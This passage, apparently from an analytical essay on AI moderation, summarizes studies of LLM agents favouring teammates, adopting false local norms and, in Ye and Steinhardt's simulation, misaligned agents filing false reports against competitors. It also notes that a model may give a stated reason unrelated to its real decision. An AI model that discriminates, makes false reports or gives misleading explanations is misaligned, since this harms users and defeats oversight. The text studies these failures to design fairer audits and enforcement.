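| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Favouritism was close to zero for most models under the egalitarian history, and never above 1.6 points. GPT-6 Astra favoured its team only after reading about others who did. When the agents produced their own history, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have judged it impartial.

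The agents also followed the group when deciding whether to sanction someone. On most models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow a teammate who had cheated. If the rest of the team excused the cheater, the share fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3, all older models. Several models also gave a cheating teammate more points than a cheating outsider. The games were small, with four to eight simulated societies in each condition, and the wording of the prompt changed the size of the effects. The results don't measure how often a deployed moderator would behave this way.

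They do expose a risk in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal to teach an AI local norms by letting it watch what a community sanctions. Suppose the forum's volunteer moderators suspend strangers for the insulting word but only warn their friends. An AI moderator that learns from those decisions may learn the favouritism along with the rule. The favouritism is a real local norm, but only among the enforcers. The strangers' own communities don't call for harsher treatment, so copying it isn't group-relative sanctioning. Such copying isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly didn't imitate favouritism towards its own team, though it did imitate generosity towards the other team.

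A model may also adopt a local norm that doesn't exist. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave three models false norms that contradicted a country's real ones. When the prompt left out the country's name, Llama and Gemma resisted the false norm in only 28.4% and 25.7% of their answers. Naming the country didn't increase resistance in any of the three models, and two of them followed the false norm more often. A false claim about local custom could therefore lead a model to discriminate where the community itself wouldn't.

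### What an audit of group-relative sanctioning would need

None of these audits tested a system whose stated purpose was to judge people by their own norms. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) came closest in *Whose Norms?*, where they asked six mostly small models to choose between a local custom and a person's wish to ignore it. In one case, a diner from Niger in an American restaurant would rather round up the bill than tip 15–20%. On average, the models held people to the custom most often when those people came from the country where the scene took place, and allowed outsiders more freedom.

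Like the experiment with the puppets Max and Henri, this study tests only whether outsiders are exempt from a local norm, because the researchers invented personal preferences unrelated to the person's home country and did not consider, for example, whether tipping is customary in Niger. The models gave advice and imposed no sanctions. Their advice favored custom more strongly in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones, which could reflect real differences in strictness or stereotypes.

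An audit of deliberate group-relative sanctioning would need at least two acts, one that only the first group accepts and one that only the second accepts. Suppose community A accepts the friendly word but condemns jokes about the dead, and community B does the reverse. The figures below are invented suspension rates for two moderators.

| Moderator | A user, word | B user, word | A user, joke | B user, joke |
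|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies each user's own norms | 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Is prejudiced against B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |

Auditors who tested only the word couldn't tell these moderators apart. Testing the joke would distinguish them, because only a moderator that applies each community's norms becomes harsher towards A. Auditors should also test acts that both communities judge alike, where any gap would be unwarranted, and messages in which a member of A clearly uses the word to hurt someone. They should vary the recipient's community too, to detect target gaps.

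The auditors would have to learn the two communities' norms from the communities themselves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ. If auditors took the norms from a model, they could repeat the moderator's mistakes and so fail to detect them.

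They would also need enough cases. If a moderator suspends 80% of users in each of two groups, and auditors test *n* independent posts per group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*).

With 100 posts per group, the margin is 11 percentage points, so the audit could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. With 1,000 posts per group, the margin is about 3.5 points. Repeating identical cases would show how much the moderator varies by chance. Auditors can also plant a gap of known size to check whether their method detects it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

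Even careful auditors can create a gap by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had received different applications in that part of the test. When the comparison was limited to the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

No published audit appears to meet these requirements. Researchers could build one with invented communities and norms, as they already do to test whether agents can learn norms. This would show whether a moderator can apply a group-relative rule consistently. Testing whether it does so in real communities would require a platform to publish such a rule and give auditors access to its moderation decisions, including evasions, delays and referrals to human reviewers.

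## Ways to adapt sanctions without treating people unequally

A forum can avoid punishing people for innocent misunderstandings without working out which community they come from. This section describes five rules that apply to every user in the same way, and tests each on the case of the two forum users who sent the same word, which is friendly only in the first user's community.

### The venue norm for everyone

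Under the simplest rule, the moderator applies the forum's published rules to every post and considers nothing about the author:

response = *V*(act)

Here *V* is the forum's list of forbidden acts, with a penalty for each. If the list bans the word and the penalty is a 24-hour suspension, both users lose their posts and are suspended.

In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) use drink-driving to illustrate the trade-off between fixed rules and flexible standards. A fixed limit on blood alcohol is too strict for some drivers and too lax for others, but it leaves little room for prejudice because an officer can apply it with a breathalyser.

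A ban on one word has similar strengths and weaknesses. Anyone can check whether a post contains the word, but the ban prohibits the first user's teasing and allows a cruel remark in more polite language.

### A common floor with local conventions above it

The forum can instead forbid a few acts everywhere and let each space on the forum set its own conventions about the rest:

response = *F*(act) if the act is on the common floor; otherwise *C*ᵥ(act)

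*F* gives the penalties for floor violations, and *C*ᵥ gives the penalties set by the space *v* where the person posted. The floor covers acts that would harm people even if their whole community accepted them. OpenAI's red-line principles work in much the same way.

The floor doesn't include the word in our example, so the moderator sanctions neither user in a channel run by the first user's community and both users in a channel run by the second user's community. But the two users posted in a shared thread, where the forum still has to choose one convention, so this rule gives the same result as the venue norm.

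Recipients could fill part of this gap by listing words they don't want others to direct at them. The forum would warn anyone about to send them a listed word, and neither user could then claim not to know the word was unwelcome. However, recipients would have to predict which words will hurt them, and a hostile user could learn from the warnings which words to use elsewhere.

### The same questions for everyone

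The moderator can also ask three questions about every post that draws a complaint:

1. **Notice.** Did the author have a reasonable chance to know the rule?
2. **Intent.** Did the author mean to express contempt?
3. **Meaning.** Should the author have expected this recipient to take the word as contempt?

A post is a violation if the answer to the second or third question is yes. The moderator penalizes the author only if the answer to the first is also yes.

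The first user commits no violation if they and the recipient have teased each other with the word for months, but does if they knew the recipient would feel insulted, even if their community uses it in a friendly way. Belonging to the community isn't enough by itself to excuse the word, and the same rules apply to an outsider who learned the friendly use from friends.

The weakness of this rule is that the second user can claim to have been joking. In the earlier example, 760 of the 1,000 people who send the word mean harm. If half of those 760 claim they were being friendly, and the moderator wrongly believes 30% of these claims, 114 people escape a penalty they deserve. Once people learn that the claim sometimes works, all 760 may make it, and 228 would escape.

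*Incentive Problems in Personalized Law* (Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which people change how they behave as well as what they claim. In its example, a hypothetical patient drinks to worsen his liver disease because sicker patients get care sooner. A forum can make gaming harder by relying on evidence that existed before the complaint, such as earlier warnings and the recipient's past replies. Even so, two careful moderators may read the same conversation differently, so users can't easily predict the outcome.

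### One finding, different responses

The forum can separate the question of whether a post broke the rules from the question of what happens to its author. Let *e* be 1 if the forum has already explained the rule to this user, and 0 if it hasn't. Then

finding = *V*(act)

response = remove and explain if *e* = 0; remove and suspend if *e* = 1

In our example, the moderator removes both posts and tells the recipient that both complaints were justified. The moderator gives each user an explanation and will suspend either one for using the word that way again. The moderator suspends users the first time they break a rule in the common floor, such as the ban on threats, because nobody needs those rules explained.

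This rule spares the second user too, even if that user meant to be cruel. Among the 1,000 senders, the 760 who meant harm face no penalty for a first insult beyond its removal. But what people do after the explanation is good evidence of their intent. Suppose 5% of the 240 friendly senders and 40% of the hostile ones use the word again. The moderator then suspends 12 friendly people, who had also been given the explanation, and 304 hostile ones, without having to guess anyone's community or intent. If hostile members of the teasing community are as likely to repeat the insult as hostile outsiders, both face the same chance of suspension.

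The rule disadvantages the friendly senders, because the forum removes all 240 of their posts, including any that the recipients enjoyed. It also depends on users keeping their accounts. Someone who can open a new account in a minute can send an insult every minute without being sanctioned, so the forum may have to stop new accounts from messaging strangers.

A forum could also adjust a sanction to how heavily it burdens each user. Finland sets some traffic fines as a share of the driver's daily income, so that a fine burdens rich and poor drivers more equally. University of Chicago's *Could personalizing laws make society more just?* (2022), an interview with the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, presents these "day fines" as an existing example of tailored punishment. On a forum, a 24-hour suspension burdens a trader who sells there far more than it burdens a casual visitor. But to equalize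 that burden, the forum would need to know how much each user depends on it, and many users would have a reason to exaggerate.

### A person's own record

Finally, the forum can increase the penalty for users who keep breaking its rules:

response = *V*(act) × *g*(*r*)

Here *r* is the number of earlier violations that the forum has confirmed against this user, and *g* grows with *r*. If *g* doubles the suspension each time, a first violation brings a one-day suspension, a second brings two days and a third brings four. The first user, who has no earlier violations, is therefore suspended for one day, and a second user with two earlier violations is suspended for four. Swapping their records would also swap their suspensions.

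Doubling also magnifies earlier mistakes. If a moderator misreads a user's dialect and wrongly penalizes them twice, the user loses one day the first time and two more the second.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether records make enforcement more accurate. Their records describe how reliable each agent is when it reports others, not how often it has broken the rules itself. AI agents competed in three simulated environments, where they marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished a shared lake. Half the agents were good and half were bad. In each of 15 rounds, any agent could report another for breaking the listed norms, and the reported agent could be removed as a result.

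The researchers made bad agents in four ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They gave others one of three prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. Combining these four methods with three environments gave 12 settings.

In the marketing and chatbot environments, agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. When any report led to immediate removal, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The researchers compared this system with four others. The scores below measure how well each system removed agents that broke the norms while keeping those that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

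| System | What happens after a report | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The reported agent is removed | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but a rejected report gets the reporter removed | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports count for more if the reporter has been reliable | 1.25 | 7.65 |
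| EscRepVote | As above, but each rejected report costs more than the last | 1.77 | 4.47 |

RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of reports the checker has accepted and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. Reports from less reliable agents have to add up to 2/3 before the system checks the accused. An agent can exploit this formula by mixing honest reports with false ones, so EscRepVote replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). If *k* is 3, one rejected report lowers a new agent's score to 2/6, and three lower it to 2/21.

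No system was best in every setting, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best system removed good agents at half the naive system's rate while removing the same share of bad ones. Backfire did very well when bad agents lied constantly, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. In the marketing environment, when agents were told only to win, Backfire removed about the same share of bad agents as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of good ones.

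These results are good evidence that an enforcement system should track how reliable its informants are. They don't show that escalating suspensions for rule-breakers would work, because the researchers didn't test that. Every agent in the simulations also had the same list of norms, while people on a global forum honestly disagree about what counts as an insult.

Because of that disagreement, EscRepVote could put one community at a disadvantage. Suppose several users from the second user's community sincerely report friendly teasing as abuse, and the moderator rejects three reports from each of them. With *k* at 3, each would then have a score of 2/21, and it would take seven more reports from such users to trigger a single check. The people most likely to feel insulted would therefore have the most trouble getting their reports checked. A forum could avoid this by lowering reporters' scores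 only for reports they should have known were false.

### A different rule for each person

A forum could go further by dropping the shared list and giving each user their own rule. In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) propose this for whole legal systems. Algorithms would use large amounts of personal data to set each person's speed limit, drinking age or consumer protections. A driver who slept badly might see a lower speed limit on the car's screen.

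Their main argument is that tailored rules achieve any law's goals more precisely, as made-to-measure shoes fit better than a single size. They also argue that unequal rules can honour equality:

1. Treating people equally means responding to every relevant difference between them.
2. A uniform rule ignores many of those differences.
3. So rules that vary from person to person can treat people more equally than a uniform rule does.

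*Personalization and Distributive Justice*, the book's chapter on this question, concludes that nothing in the framework violates equality before the law. Steps 1 and 2 are plausible, but step 3 holds only if lawmakers choose the right differences and measure them well. People disagree about this in the case of our two users.

Ben-Shahar's proposal in *What Is Personalized Law?* gives little support to judging people by their group's norms, because he rejects treating people merely as members of a group, especially one defined by race, sex or age. His system would combine so many facts about each person that everyone becomes "a pool of one". On the forum, it might let the first user send the word to twelve particular people and the second to three, based on each user's past conversations and warnings.

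Group membership may still affect the results even when it is left out of the data. Ben-Shahar acknowledges in the interview that "everything in America is correlated with race", so an algorithm can pick up race through postcodes and much else. Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, thinks data-driven rules of this kind would probably affect racial groups differently.

#### Endicott: law has to be general

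The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that giving everyone their own law would mean having no law, because law governs a community through general rules. In *Law is Impersonal*, he separates two proposals that the book he criticises treats as one. In one of the book's examples, a man called David gets a $97 parking fine while a friend with a lower income pays $39 in the same neighbourhood. Endicott has no objection if the city multiplies the basic fine by 2.5 for people in a higher income band, because both fines follow from one general rule. He objects to a system in which a machine calculates David's fine from everything about him, because David would have no reason for the amount except that the machine had produced it.

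This distinction helps sort a forum's options. Users can read the three questions about notice, intent and meaning, or the formula for repeat violations, and work out roughly what should happen to them. They couldn't do that with a personal limit that a model had inferred from thousands of their messages. Endicott and Yeung accept machine-made decisions where nobody needs a reason, such as when a traffic light should change. A forum may not need to give reasons for the order in which it reviews complaints, but it does need to give them for a suspension, because suspending someone means telling them they did wrong.

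Endicott is writing about states, and a forum's users can leave more easily than citizens can. His objection is therefore weaker against a small hobby forum than against a platform that people need for work or politics.

#### Eidenmueller: precision for what?

Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, argues that precision can't justify personalized law, since a more precise tool is only as good as its purpose. He thinks the purpose that fits it best is welfarism, which judges rules only by how well off they make people. He considers this philosophy highly problematic and warns that a state that used the technology to pursue it to the end would become a totalitarian dystopia. He would rather have states control "wild" personalization by powerful companies, which could include a forum's owners.

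Eidenmueller's argument applies to some kinds of tailoring more than others. Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest setting criminal sanctions by what it takes to deter each offender. Suppose two users send the same insult with the same intent, but a warning would stop one of them and only a week's suspension would stop the other. A forum that chose sanctions only for their results would give the two users different ones, although they are equally to blame. A forum that based sanctions on what each user knew and meant would treat them alike. This second approach also tailors sanctions to individuals, but it is justified by blame and doesn't need welfarism. Ben-Shahar and Porat also appeal to desert and need, so Eidenmueller seems to overstate how much their project depends on welfare.

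#### Noticing injustice and resisting it together

Stremitzer (2024), in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, argues that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalized rules weaken legal activism and people's ability to enforce rights socially. Suppose the moderator starts wrongly suspending members of one community for a word that the forum permits. Under a single rule, each of them can point to someone who used the word and kept their account, and they can all make the same complaint. If everyone has a different limit, none of them can tell whether the others were treated unfairly.

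Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that when ordinary people punish wrongdoing themselves, such as by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. For example, users who want to boycott a forum over unfair suspensions have to agree that the suspensions were unfair.

Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, adds that a rule that balances two people's interests can't be tailored to only one of them. If each driver has a personal speed limit, other drivers can't tell who is speeding. On the forum, a rule fitted closely to the first user could easily leave out the interests of the person who received the word. Hellgardt also worries about stigma, as when a 25-year-old who is legally barred from buying alcohol has to tell friends about it.

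#### The authors' replies

Ben-Shahar and Porat anticipated many such objections, though their replies don't directly answer Endicott or Eidenmueller. In the interview, Ben-Shahar says equality under uniform laws is already a myth, because police officers choose whom to stop, and drivers can rarely prove that an officer was biased. He says people can inspect an algorithm's factors, and a programmer can change a bad one. He also expects the system to treat people more harshly in some areas and more gently in others, so that nobody is worse off everywhere. He admits the system could collapse if people came to see it as systematic discrimination against them.

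The point about inspection is the best of these replies, and it works for a simple formula with a few published factors. It is much weaker for a large language model, which has no single line of code that makes it suspend people. *Unstable Personalized Law* (2024) raises the further difficulty that predictions about the same person can change from one version of a model to the next. A user who behaved exactly as before could then lose permission to use a word after a routine update. Gentler treatment elsewhere also does little to make up for an unfair suspension.

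The two sides disagree less about coordination than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Porat agree that personalization suits some laws badly, particularly where a right is valuable because everyone shares it, as with voting. University of Chicago's *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* quotes Porat as saying that any change should come gradually, in areas with reliable data. A shared forum's rules about insults are valuable partly because people can rely on one another to know them, so even by Ben-Shahar and Porat's own reasoning, these rules are a poor place to start personalizing.

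### What each rule gives up

None of the five rules requires the moderator to decide which community a user belongs to. They differ more in how well they protect speakers and recipients and in how easily people can cheat.

| Rule | Fair notice | Recipient's complaint | Does group matter indirectly? | False claims | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue norm | Good if the forum publishes its list | Upheld whoever sent the word | The list may reflect the majority's norms | Few | Easy |
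| Common floor and local conventions | Good for regulars, poor for visitors | Depends on the space, except for floor violations | Only through who runs each space | Few | Easy once the floor is fixed |
| Same questions | Very good | Rejected if the author made a reasonable mistake | Dialect may affect how the moderator reads intent | Many, about intent | Hard |
| One finding, different responses | Very good | Upheld, though the penalty may seem too light | The list may reflect the majority's norms | New accounts | Fairly easy |
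| Own record | Good after a clear first warning | Upheld, with a penalty that depends on the author's past | Past errors may follow group lines | New accounts and malicious reports | Easy to check the sum, harder to check the record |

The venue norm makes no allowance for innocent mistakes. Under a common floor with local conventions, the same person may be protected from insults in one channel but not in the next. Asking everyone the same questions is fairest to the speaker, but it makes outcomes less predictable and sometimes leaves a hurt recipient with only an explanation. Explaining before penalizing protects both sides fairly well, but the forum can't punish a malicious first insult. A rule based on records denies people the fresh start they get when the forum judges each post on its own.

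A forum can combine the rules so that each makes up for another's weakness. The moderator would first check the common floor, then use the venue norm to decide whether a post stays up. Anyone who broke a convention for the first time would get an explanation. The moderator would consider the harder questions about intent and meaning only if the author contested the finding or used the word again. In the example of 1,000 senders, 316 people repeated the word, so if nobody contested the first removal, the moderator would face those questions in 316 cases instead of 1,000. Each confirmed violation would lengthen later suspensions until it expired, perhaps after a year.

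Under this combination, friends who use the word affectionately in a shared thread may still have their posts removed, and they have to object before the moderator considers what they meant. The forum could remove fewer of these posts by acting only when the recipient complains, but then recipients who are afraid to complain would lose protection.

### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

Endicott and Yeung point out that legal systems already guard against arbitrary decisions with independent hearings, stated reasons and appeals. A forum needs similar safeguards whichever rule it chooses.

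The forum has to publish the details that decide cases under each rule. For the common floor, users need the full list of forbidden acts and the test for adding new ones. For the questions about intent, they need to know what evidence counts. If the forum gives explanations before penalties, it has to say whether one explanation covers one word or all insults. If it uses records of past violations, it has to say when an old violation stops counting.

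The moderator should then give a reason that fits the published rule, such as "we explained this rule to you on 3 May, and you used the word again." Endicott and Yeung distinguish a reason from a technical account of how a model reached its output, because a reason is something a responsible person weighed and can defend. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. Auditors can test for this by changing the stated fact, for example by deleting the May explanation from the file, and running the case again. If the moderator still suspends the user, the stated reason wasn't the real one.

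An appeal should go to a person who can correct the user's record as well as the latest penalty. Suppose a user is suspended for one day for a first violation and two days for a second, then shows that the first finding was a mistake. The forum should cancel that finding and recalculate the second suspension, which was a day too long. The recipient of a message also needs a right of appeal, because a moderator may accept that the sender meant well when only the recipient may know that the two had already quarrelled over the word.

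Endicott and Yeung also warn that systems that learn from past data can keep repeating old patterns. If many people win appeals about the same word, the forum should change its published rule, since most people with the same complaint will never have appealed.
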